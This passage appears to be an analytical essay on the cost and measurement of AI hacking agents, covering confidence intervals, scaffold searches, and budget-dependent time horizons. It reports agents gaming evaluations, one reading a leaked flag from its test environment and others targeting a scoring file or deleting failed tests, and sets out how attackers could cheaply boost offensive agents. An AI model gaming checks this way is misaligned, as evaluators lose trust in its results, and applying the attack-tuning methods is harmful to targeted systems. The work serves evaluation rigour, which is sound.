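One success in 24 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 21% for the true success rate. If that was the result of Irregular's network challenge, the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. A second success would have roughly halved the $965 estimate. AISI also warns that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely, and that its curves could shift with more runs.

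With so few successes, a single false one greatly distorts the estimate, so the record of each success is worth reading. During the web tests by Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent ran out of ideas for attacking a website and began exploring its own test environment. A configuration mistake had left open a database with information about the running agents, including the "flag", the secret text that proves a break-in. The agent submitted the flag, and a verifier that checks only the flag would count this as a success.

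Zero successes leave a wide range too. If the true rate were 3%, an agent would still fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. More generally, n failures and no successes put a 95% upper limit on the success rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

Dividing the cost of a run by that upper limit on the success rate gives a minimum cost per success, which is about a third of the total spent. A hundred failures at $1 each rule out only a cost per success below $34. To rule out a break-in for $1,000, an evaluator has to spend about $3,000 without a success. Irregular contrasts a task unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. If the money is spread over many runs, the $10,000 rules out a cost per success below about $3,300, while the $2 rules out almost no cost that would matter.

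Irregular regards zero successes as a likely capability threshold, though it notes that a confidence interval is possible. But luck could easily explain the difference between zero successes and one. One success in 100 runs is compatible with success rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and none in 100 with rates up to 3%. The data therefore don't justify reporting an infinite cost per success, especially with as few attempts as the eight per problem that Erol and colleagues made, since zero successes in eight is compatible with a rate of up to 31%. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* marks the cost as undefined in such cases, which is safer but omits the minimum cost, the figure that readers worried about attackers need most.

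The minimum applies only to the configuration and cutoff the evaluator tested. In the invented example, 100 runs with a $1 cutoff produced no successes, which rules out a cost per success below $34 at that cutoff. With a $2 cutoff, the same system costs $25 per success.

If the agent never solved a task, the evaluator should report the upper limit on the success rate and the minimum cost per success, along with the usual record of runs, cutoffs and spending. The report should also say whether anyone has solved the task, because an agent would also never solve a broken task. Wiz Research and Irregular had an experienced human tester solve all ten of their challenges before the agents tried them. An entry might read: "No success in 100 runs with a $20 cutoff; $1,900 spent; 90 runs reached the cutoff and 10 gave up; success rate below 3% and cost per success above $640, at 95% confidence; a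 human tester solved the task in two hours." Because 90 runs were still going at $20, the next thing to try is a higher cutoff.

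## Searching automatically for cheap configurations that work

A hundred failed runs of one configuration set a minimum cost per success for that configuration only. An attacker can use a different one, and may not need much skill to find it. In a configuration search, a program changes an agent system, tests the new version on practice tasks, keeps the change if that version does well, and repeats. The attacker supplies the practice tasks, a verifier and some money.

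Such searches would matter less if a model could learn to do alone whatever a scaffold helps it do, because testing the model thoroughly would then be enough. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. Inside a scaffold that called it 85 times and merged its candidate solutions, the model solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned the same model on transcripts of those runs and had it answer in a single pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. Matching the scaffold's accuracy in a single pass required a model more than twice the size.

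They also prove that a gap can be unavoidable, using the example of finding a route through a network. If a model can tell whether two points are directly connected, a simple scaffold can find the route by keeping track of where it has been. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model of fixed depth can find the route in every network in a single pass.

### Propose, test, keep, repeat

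Many current methods follow *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), which describes a search as three choices: which agents it can express, how it moves among them and how it scores them. In the paper's method, a designer model writes each new agent as code, so it can change the prompts, the tools and the order of the steps. The designer starts with an archive of known designs and their scores. It describes a new idea, writes the code and reviews it twice. The search program then runs the agent on practice tasks, gives the designer up to five chances to fix errors, and adds the agent and its score to the archive for the next round.

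Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds of search on visual puzzles, using 20 for practice and keeping 60 others for testing. GPT-4 designed the agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best design combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when it first appeared. On other benchmarks, the search produced agents that beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4% in mathematics.

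The archive may have contributed less than these results suggest. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran the same kind of search on four question-answering benchmarks. The best hand-designed agents averaged 49.0 out of 100 on the test questions. A search that showed the designer every earlier design reached 52.2, but one that showed it only the seven starting designs reached 55.9. Showing it the best seven designs so far gave 55.2, effectively a tie with 55.9 given three runs of each.

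Newer methods give the designer better evidence. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent writes new scaffolds after reading the code, scores and run records of earlier ones, according to *HERO* (2026). *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), which adapts scaffolds to small models to make agents cheaper, reports that more rounds and more testing help only if the designer can work out why the agent failed, which is harder when the run records are heavily shortened. Without a log of past changes, the designer tends to rediscover the same fixes. Several independent searches also use a budget better than one long search.

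The designer and the worker can be different models. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 for up to 40 rounds of design and Gemini 3.5 Flash to carry out the tasks. An attacker could pay for a strong model during the search and run only a cheap one afterwards. A strong commercial model might refuse to design a hacking agent, but the search may not need such a model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to edit its own scaffold. Its results on text classification were comparable to those of *Meta-Harness*, which used a frontier model as the designer. However, text classification is very different from hacking, and *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* found that less capable models are harder to improve, which probably limits how cheap a model the search can use.

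### Eight processor-hours on a hacking benchmark

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with little money and no outside help. They put Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, into an existing scaffold. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a contest for high-school students. They removed ten that were impossible, for instance because a server no longer existed, and split the other 90 into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. The budget was 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, which they priced at under $36.

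They tried five ways of spending it.

| Method | When the attacker pays | What 8 processor-hours allow | Needs a target that resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the attempt | Per target | Up to 33 attempts of 20 steps | Yes |
| Making attempts longer | Per target | 5 attempts of 50 steps | Only for the repeats |
| Revising the instructions after each failure | Per target | Up to 15 attempts | Yes |
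| Fine-tuning the model on its own successes | Before use | One round of training, at 7.1 hours including tests | No |
| Searching for a better workflow | Before use | About three rounds, at 2.1 hours each | No |

The baseline agent solved 58% of the test tasks. The best result was more than 40% higher, so the improved agent solved at least 81%.

However, that baseline makes only one attempt at each task, while the methods with the largest gains make several. Running an agent once through the 36 test tasks took about 1.1 processor-hours, or 14 cents per task, while the full budget is almost a dollar per task, so the headline figure does not compare methods at equal cost. Part of the gain comes simply from retrying. If every task had the same 58% chance of success on each attempt, a second attempt would raise the share solved to 82%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so reaching 82% takes more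 attempts.

It is more informative to compare the methods at the same budget. Revising the instructions worked better than plain repetition, even though it allowed fewer than half as many attempts within that budget. Each revision needed only one extra call to the model. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that pass@k can understate what an attacker could do.

The workflow search, which is closest to the method of Hu and colleagues, found better designs, even when the same model was both designer and worker. But it cost too much to rank first at this budget. Nearly all of each round's cost came from testing the new workflow on the practice tasks, and the results were noisy because the designer received only a success rate. The gains from fine-tuning on 33 successful practice runs also carried over to the test tasks. Training for twice as long improved single attempts on the practice tasks,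 but it made the model's attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less.

Wei and colleagues compared their study with seven earlier evaluations, including tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Five of the seven allowed repeated attempts, but none involved revising the instructions, fine-tuning the model on its own successes or searching for a better workflow.

The tasks were fairly easy and the model is now old, so equal-cost tests of current open-weight models are a better guide to what attackers can do today. However, the study did not allow help that a real attacker could easily get, such as a stronger model, a web search or a person who reads the failed runs.

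### When the target does not reset

The methods that did best at $36 rely on starting again after a failure. An attacker who has copied a program or a file of encrypted passwords can retry as often as the budget allows. Wei and colleagues call such targets non-stateful. They call a target stateful if it reacts to failures, as a login page does when it locks the account. For stateful targets, they counted only one attempt per task, and the gains were smaller. Making attempts longer stopped helping at 40 steps, which took about 2.5 of the 8 processor-hours.

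The remaining option is to spend before the attack. The attacker studies the target from outside, builds an imitation, and improves the agent on it before making the real attempt. The attacker needs a higher success rate per attempt when the defender notices failures. A search could raise that rate, but a larger budget for the attack itself could not. However, the imitation has to be good, and an outsider may not know enough about the target to build a good one.

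### When a search pays for itself

Money spent before use buys something the attacker can use again. If a search costs D and lowers the cost per success from E₀ to E₁, it pays for itself after

D / (E₀ − E₁) successes.

Suppose a $300 search lowers the cost per success from $25 to $10. Each success then saves $15, so the search pays for itself after 20 successes. After 100, the attacker has spent $1,300 including the search, compared with $2,500 without it.

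The lone individual with ten targets would never recover the $300, but the criminal group with a thousand probably would. An evaluator still can't dismiss a configuration just because it was expensive to find, since someone may publish it.

The break-even calculation assumes that the attacker could have afforded the attack without the search. An attacker with $1,000 can't count on a success that costs $2,000 on average. A $300 search that lowers that average to $400 is worth paying for even if the attacker has only one target.

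Evidence is mixed on whether searches save money in practice. El and colleagues added the cost of designing an agent to the cost of running it and calculated when the cost per correct answer would fall below that of a hand-designed agent. On two of their four benchmarks, it fell below after about 15,000 questions. On the other two it never did, because the new agents also cost more to run. The questions were cheap to answer, so there was little to save on each. If a search cost $15 and broke even after 15,000 questions, it would save only a tenth of a cent per correct answer.

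Longer tasks leave more room for savings. *HarnessFlow* (2026) searched a branching tree of scaffold designs and tested them with the inexpensive model GPT-5.4-mini. The scaffolds it found cost an average of $0.232 per task across six benchmarks, compared with $0.398 to $0.561 for hand-built ones. If the success rate stayed the same, a $300 search would pay for itself after roughly 900 to 1,800 tasks. None of these results cover break-ins, where a single success can be worth far more than the inference costs.

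### Winners that do not hold up

A search selects whatever raises the score on its practice tasks, and some of those changes don't help on other tasks. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Harmony Harness*, where the task was to write code that works and withstands a known attack. They searched on 30 tasks from the SecRepoBench benchmark, then tested on 30 other tasks with familiar kinds of fault and 30 with unfamiliar kinds. The table shows how many percentage points each search added to the original scaffold's share of secure solutions.

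| Search method | What it tried to improve | Gain on practice tasks | Gain on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Working code only | 3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-Harness | Security only | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Meta-Harness | Both | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Both, as a single score | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmony Harness | Both, kept separate | 36.6 | 20.0 |

One task is worth 3.3 points, so the small differences mean little, but the loss between the two columns is much larger than 3.3 points. In a related comparison, a scaffold that had won on the practice tasks produced working and secure code on 35.0% of the 60 held-out tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original scaffold.

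One reason is that winning agents can have the practice tasks built into their code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a method in which an agent repeatedly rewrites its own program, produced several such agents, including one that assumed every fault was the same kind of memory error. Harmony Harness stores general components separately from those that suit only one benchmark, and moves misplaced ones as part of its search. When Yu and colleagues transferred only the general components to another benchmark, they produced working and secure code 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.9% for the original scaffold and 39.3% for a scaffold from Meta-Harness.

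Overfitting is a bigger problem for an evaluator than for some attackers. An attacker whose targets all run the same software loses little by using an agent that works only on that software.

Luck can make one configuration look better than the others even if none is overfitted. Suppose a search tries 20 configurations on 50 practice tasks each, and all of them have a true success rate of 30%. The best will score about 42% on average. At a fixed cost per run, its cost per success would look nearly 30% lower than it really is. On one of El and colleagues' benchmarks, the best agents from one version of the search averaged 76.6% on the practice questions and 65.8% on the test questions, although harder test questions could explain some of that drop.

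*StarHarness* (2026) guards against both problems by dividing the tasks into three sets. The designer sees the results on the first set, the search program chooses among candidates using a hidden second set, and nobody uses the third until the search is over. The chosen candidate's score on the third set is the one to report.

A search can also expose faults in the scoring. When Yu and colleagues deliberately ran one without their usual protections, the agent immediately targeted the file that calculated the score, and the run then reported 100% on every measure. Their normal set-up runs each test in an isolated container without network access, keeps the held-out tasks out of that container, and restores the scoring files after every change. The search program also checks that each new scaffold still contains all of its parent's internal tests, since the easiest way for the agent to get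 past a failed test is to delete it.

Even these protections did not prevent another false perfect score. In one variant, the designer could read the scorer's raw error messages, and the search accepted any scaffold that didn't reduce the share of working code. This variant reached 100% for both function and security on 30 tasks where the original scaffold had scored 46.7%. Yu and colleagues read the runs and found that the code was not secure. No one had altered the scorer, but the search had found scaffolds whose code passed its particular checks, which is why a high practice score alone should not set off an alarm.

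A scaffold search may improve an agent and still be a worse use of money than a simpler method. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) objects that earlier studies had not compared scaffold searches with simpler methods, such as repeated attempts, at the same budget. In its own equal-budget tests, scaffold search looked promising for long games. Searching for a scaffold suited to the particular game beat the simpler search by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and by 11% on a second set. These games are hard, their rules are new to the agent, and they give detailed feedback along the way. A long attack on a network may be just as hard and unfamiliar, but if the only feedback is whether the attacker got in, a search has much less information to guide it, as in the workflow experiment by Wei and colleagues.

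### Searching without testing everything

Testing accounts for most of the cost of a search. Running 40 configurations five times on each of 50 tasks costs $10,000 at $1 per run. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) defines the problem as finding the best scaffold with a fixed amount of testing. An evaluator can save money by dropping weak configurations early or by using fewer tasks.

Successive halving is a simple way to drop weak configurations early. The evaluator spends the same small amount on every configuration, drops the worse half, and spends more on each of the rest, repeating this until few remain. With 16 configurations and $1 runs, an evaluator could give each one 10 runs, then give the best eight 20 more each, the best four 40 more and the last two 80 more. That costs $640, compared with $2,400 for 150 runs of all 16. Another $200 would pay for 100 runs each of the winner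 and the original configuration on fresh tasks.

Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, tried this on the records of 34 agents that had each attempted the same 48 software repairs. Running every agent on every repair had cost $5,399.89. They wanted a search that would, in 80% of cases, choose an affordable agent whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable one. Successive halving achieved this for $353.62, or 6.55% of the full cost. Testing every agent on randomly chosen tasks took $755.98 to do the same.

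These savings come from replays of old results in which the cost of each run was known in advance. When the researchers hid the costs, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of seven benchmarks, whereas with known costs it had been cheapest on six and tied on the seventh. With a quarter of the full budget, it chose the most accurate affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, but its choices were on average just 1.4 points less accurate than that agent.

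The goal was so modest because 48 tasks are too few to distinguish agents that perform similarly. Suppose one agent solves m tasks that the other fails, and the other solves none that the first fails. If the agents were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below 5% when m is 6. The smallest gap that could be significant at the 5% level is therefore six tasks out of 48, or 12.5 percentage points. Real agents each solve some tasks that the other fails, so Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that a true gap of about 21 points is needed for an 80% chance of detecting it. Confirming that a search improved an agent by ten points takes many more tasks.

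Using fewer tasks works well for estimating one agent's success rate. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing a subset without running the agent first. One method sorts the tasks into categories, for example by the project they come from, and takes one from each in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, it selected 100 of the 500 software faults and reduced the cost of testing GPT-5.2 Codex from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points in the estimated success rate. Random selection is nearly as good and less likely to go badly wrong. Its typical error on SWE-bench Verified was 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for sorting by category, but on a set of competitive programming problems its error was 4.2 points, compared with 13.8 for sorting by category.

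Testing for dangerous abilities on only the hardest tasks gives a misleading success rate. When Asgari and colleagues had a language model pick the tasks it judged hardest, the typical agent failed 53% of them, compared with about 27% of the full set. Reporting only the hard-task result would make the agent look much less capable than it is. Task selection can also distort cost estimates. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest repairs cost $4.38 per attempt and medium ones $2.59, so a test on medium tasks alone underestimated the cost of the whole set by about 20%. A small random sample, used only to measure costs, largely removed the error.

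The savings from dropping agents and from dropping tasks overlap, because successive halving already runs weak candidates on only a few tasks. Both methods also work best when successes are common, but successes are often rare on dangerous tasks. A configuration that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of its first ten runs. If most candidates score zero, the first round eliminates half of them more or less at random, possibly including the only one that works. An evaluator can reduce this risk by scoring partial progress in the early rounds, such as the number of stages an agent completes in a simulated attack, and requiring full success only from the finalists.

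## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete on a budget

A success rate depends on how hard the test's tasks are, so an agent that solves 40% of one benchmark may be more capable than an agent that solves 80% of an easier one. The time horizon puts such results on a common scale. It is the length of task an agent can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR researchers introduced it in a 2025 paper, and their best-known chart plots each model's horizon against its release date. The chart leaves out the budget, although the same agent can have a horizon of 40 minutes or four hours depending on how many tokens it may use.

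### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long it takes people. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One eight-hour task requires making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. The researchers had no human attempts for 21 of the tasks and estimated those lengths themselves.

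Agents then attempt each task about eight times, and every run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at human level. Finally, they fit a logistic curve for each agent:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and h and β are fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and the curve predicts a 77% chance of success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

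Those percentages average over tasks that differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends on whose time the evaluators measure. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are closer to those that contractors' times would give, since its human testers usually start a task with no background on it.

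Between 2019 and early 2025, the best models' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. In an interview recorded in September 2025 (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), METR researcher David Rein thought a doubling time of four months fitted the models since 2024 better, but he had very low confidence in it.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect very different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If doubling an agent's budget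 raises its horizon from 4 minutes to 15, its ability may have improved very little.

There is also little data on the longest tasks. As of its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

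Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

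### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it aims for a budget that doesn't limit the model's performance. It now runs the model six times on each task, up to a token and time limit, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. In 2025 the token limit was about 8 million, according to Rein, and the scaffold showed the limit to the model.

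AISI did the opposite in an earlier post on hacking tasks, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It capped every model at 2.5 million tokens per task, knowing that this understated what the models could do. Without the cap, AISI couldn't calculate an 80% horizon for the newest models, because their success curves never fell to 80%.

In its July 2026 study, AISI measured how the tokens an agent needs grow with the length of the task. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it took the cheapest successful run by any agent and compared the tokens used with the human time. The relationship was roughly a power law:

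tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task ten times as long therefore needs five to ten times as many tokens. (AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Taken literally, those steps are steeper than its own fitted exponent, so they are only a rough guide.)

Suppose a one-hour task takes a million tokens and token use grows in proportion to task length (an exponent of 1). With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the agent gets a full attempt at every one-hour task but has no real chance at an eight-hour task, even if it could solve half of those with 8 million. The logistic fit treats the unfinished runs as failures, so the estimated horizon is too short. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with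 a budget below 30 million tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) seems to contradict AISI's trend, since experts' difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens agents used on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. However, only three of those repairs were rated above four hours, whereas AISI compared tasks ranging from very short to very long. The SWE-bench analysis also counts all the tokens agents used, including those wasted, while AISI looked only at the cheapest successful attempt. The two results are compatible if human time predicts the budget for a whole benchmark fairly well but predicts it poorly for any single task. AISI also reports a lot of variation around its trend, which it has tested only in hacking and software.

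At the smallest budgets, an agent cannot reason in writing. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated horizons for models that had to answer without written reasoning, and put GPT-5.5's at about three minutes, with an interval from 48 seconds to 62 minutes. Its tasks differed from METR's and AISI's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### The same tasks at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

To see how much its own cap had lowered its estimates, AISI recalculated its 80% horizons for hacking at several token budgets, counting only successes within each budget. At the current frontier, the horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

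Twenty times as many tokens lengthened the horizon six- or sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, the power law would predict at least a twentyfold increase. The agents were evidently limited by ability as well, and a still larger budget would probably bring smaller gains than the power law predicts.

The 14-hour figure also calls for some caution because it is longer than any task in the hacking suite AISI described in its earlier post, where the longest takes 12 hours. Only six of those tasks take eight hours or more. Two of the newest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all six even with 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks do little to distinguish the two models. Experts made timed attempts at just over a third of the suite, and the other task lengths are estimates.

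The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of a large budget. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them every 2.9 months. Going from one hour to sixteen takes four doublings, or about 19 months at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, so a government that plans around the small-budget trend could be seven months late in preparing for sixteen-hour horizons. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% figure.

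### Does an hour of agent work cost more each year?

A longer horizon matters less if reaching it costs more than hiring a person to do the same work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divides the cost of a task at an agent's horizon by the length of that horizon. This gives the agent's cost per hour of human work it replaces.

This price can't be calculated from METR's total spending, because METR often keeps runs going long after an agent has stopped improving, and the total may be many times what the result required. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which plots several models' horizons against spending on logarithmic scales. Points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. The cheapest such line that touches a model's curve gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the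 point where they touch the model's sweet spot. He marked the curve as flattening at the point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

| | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its final plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 on 90-minute tasks |
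| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 would cost about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, which is less than three times as long. If it fails half the time at $240 per attempt, each success costs $480, twice what the engineer would charge.

Across the models on the chart, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs. Ord sees moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep growing. The evidence is too limited to fully support this conclusion. The chart covers only a handful of models, and its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates that Ord suspects are several times too high. Some agents also waited until the last moment to submit their answers, which distorts the ends of their curves. Ord also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, although that trend is the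 subject of the essay's title.

Rein gave a more favorable estimate, in which a run of 8 million tokens on one of METR's longer tasks costs at most a tenth of what an expert would charge. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the comparison depends on the length of the task. At $120 an hour, an $80 run costs far less than the $960 an engineer would earn for an eight-hour task, but the same as an engineer's wages for a 40-minute task. In 2025, agents usually failed the eight-hour tasks, and most of their successes were on tasks where human work is also cheap. Rein also expected very long tasks to become expensive for agents and thought it would be important to measure success against cost.

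Ord measured the price of getting the most out of each model. Someone with a fixed budget needs to know how long a task that budget will cover and how fast that length is changing. AISI's original trend comes close to measuring this because it held tokens constant. Horizons still doubled every 4.7 months, so heavier token use can't explain the growth, although newer models may cost more per token. The best horizons could get more expensive per hour while any given horizon gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that pattern in benchmark prices, where the record-holding model cost more each year and the price of reaching a fixed score fell.

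A spending cap can be a share of the human cost or a fixed sum, and the choice affects the result. At a wage of $120 an hour, a cap of one tenth of the human cost allows $12 for a one-hour task and $120 for a ten-hour task. If AISI's exponent is right, this cap grows with task length at least as fast as the tokens needed, so it doesn't cut off the longest tasks first. It suits an employer deciding whether to use agents in place of staff. An intruder with $100 to spend per target has the same budget whatever an expert would charge, so the relevant horizon is the one measured at a fixed sum.

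### How a dollar cap can reverse a ranking

In an invented example with two configurations, the first uses a small open-weight model that costs 25 cents per million tokens, needs 4 million tokens for each hour of human work, and can't complete tasks longer than two hours. The second uses a flagship model that costs $5 per million tokens, needs only 2 million per hour, and can complete tasks of up to 12 hours. An hour of work therefore costs $1 with the small model and $10 with the flagship. To keep the arithmetic simple, each configuration always succeeds on tasks up to its limit and always fails on longer ones.

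| Cap per task | Small model's horizon | Flagship's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| $10 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| $100 | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| None | 2 hours | 12 hours |

Below $20 per task, the small model has the longer horizon. If the dangerous job is a break-in that takes an expert 90 minutes, the small model can do it for $1.50 and the flagship for $15. An evaluator who tests both without a cap will measure a horizon of 2 hours for the small model and 12 for the flagship, and will naturally worry about the flagship. A safety policy that applies only to models with horizons above four hours would never cover the small model.

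Real success rates decline gradually, so the crossover would be less sharp, but rankings do change with the budget. In *Infrathon* (2026), where agents try to make AI infrastructure run faster, the winner on an individual task could change with more time even after the overall ranking had settled. The best way to use the budget also varied between models. With the same number of processor-hours, Claude scored higher with several short runs than with one long run on three of the six tasks, while Astra did better with one long run on all six.

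### When people become the better buy

METR has proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, partly because the time horizon doesn't fully specify a budget. The expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which an agent and a human make equal progress. The agent usually achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human usually achieves more on larger ones. The measure needs a task with a continuous score, so that an evaluator can plot both agent and human progress against spending.

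METR tried this measurement on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated how much it cost for people to cut the training time by 1%. Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six improvements that together cut it by 9.8%, which is about 14 hours of work per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours of work behind each record from the code and the discussions. These estimates were lower, at about 10 hours per 1%, so METR scaled them up by 58% to match what the contributors had reported. It settled on roughly 16 hours per 1%, which is $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

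An agent's expenditure horizon, B, is then the point where

agent's improvement in % after spending B = B / $2,500.

METR started six models from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 H100 processors and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, achieving about a 1.3% improvement for $3,300, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. These sums are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the contest.

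Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that keeps its best result will seem to improve by luck alone. METR therefore reran every solution that appeared to be an improvement more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which is why their horizons are $0. Even when gains held up, the contest's maintainer would not have accepted all of them. He or she would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and rejected changes that were too closely fitted to the exact finishing line.

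Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a budget that counted only tokens would have missed most of the spending. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because METR left processor time out of the human price, though the two contributors had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 each on it across all their records. METR attributes much of the agents' cost to its scaffold, which gave them constant access to expensive hardware, but doesn't expect a cheaper scaffold to change the horizons much. The agents made most of their gains early and then levelled off, so even if they had reached the same plateau for half the money, the human line would cross it at almost the same point.

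The human price matters far more. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, slightly behind GPT-5.5 at $160. At $10,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 has a horizon of $14,400 and GPT-5.5 has one of $9,400. The $14,400 figure is more than METR allowed any run to spend, so it relies on the assumption that the agent would have found no further improvements. METR considers its $2,500 estimate of the human price highly uncertain, so the dollar values deserve little weight on their own. The difference between models that made real progress and models that made none is much more reliable.

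Running an agent twice may not double its gain, even if it does better than a human for $1,000. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that reaches only the lower branches clears them quickly, leaving nothing within reach for a second run. People can reach higher branches, so they overtake the agent as the budget grows.

Once an agent can reach every branch, its curve no longer crosses the human one. The agent produces more improvement than people for the same money at any budget, so the expenditure horizon is undefined. METR would then describe the agent as it describes people, by the dollars needed for each 1% of improvement. If this happened across all frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automating the field.

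The idea only partly applies to hacking. A break-in usually succeeds or fails as a whole, so there is no smooth curve to draw, though a long attack could be scored by stage. The price of human labour is also harder to estimate, because a criminal can't hire a trustworthy specialist at the ordinary wage. If skilled accomplices are expensive or impossible to find, an agent remains the better choice at budgets well above those where a law-abiding company would switch to people.

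### What task length leaves out about danger

Time horizons measure how difficult tasks are, not how much harm they can do. For example, a ten-minute task that wipes a hospital's records ranks below a harmless ten-hour puzzle on this measure.

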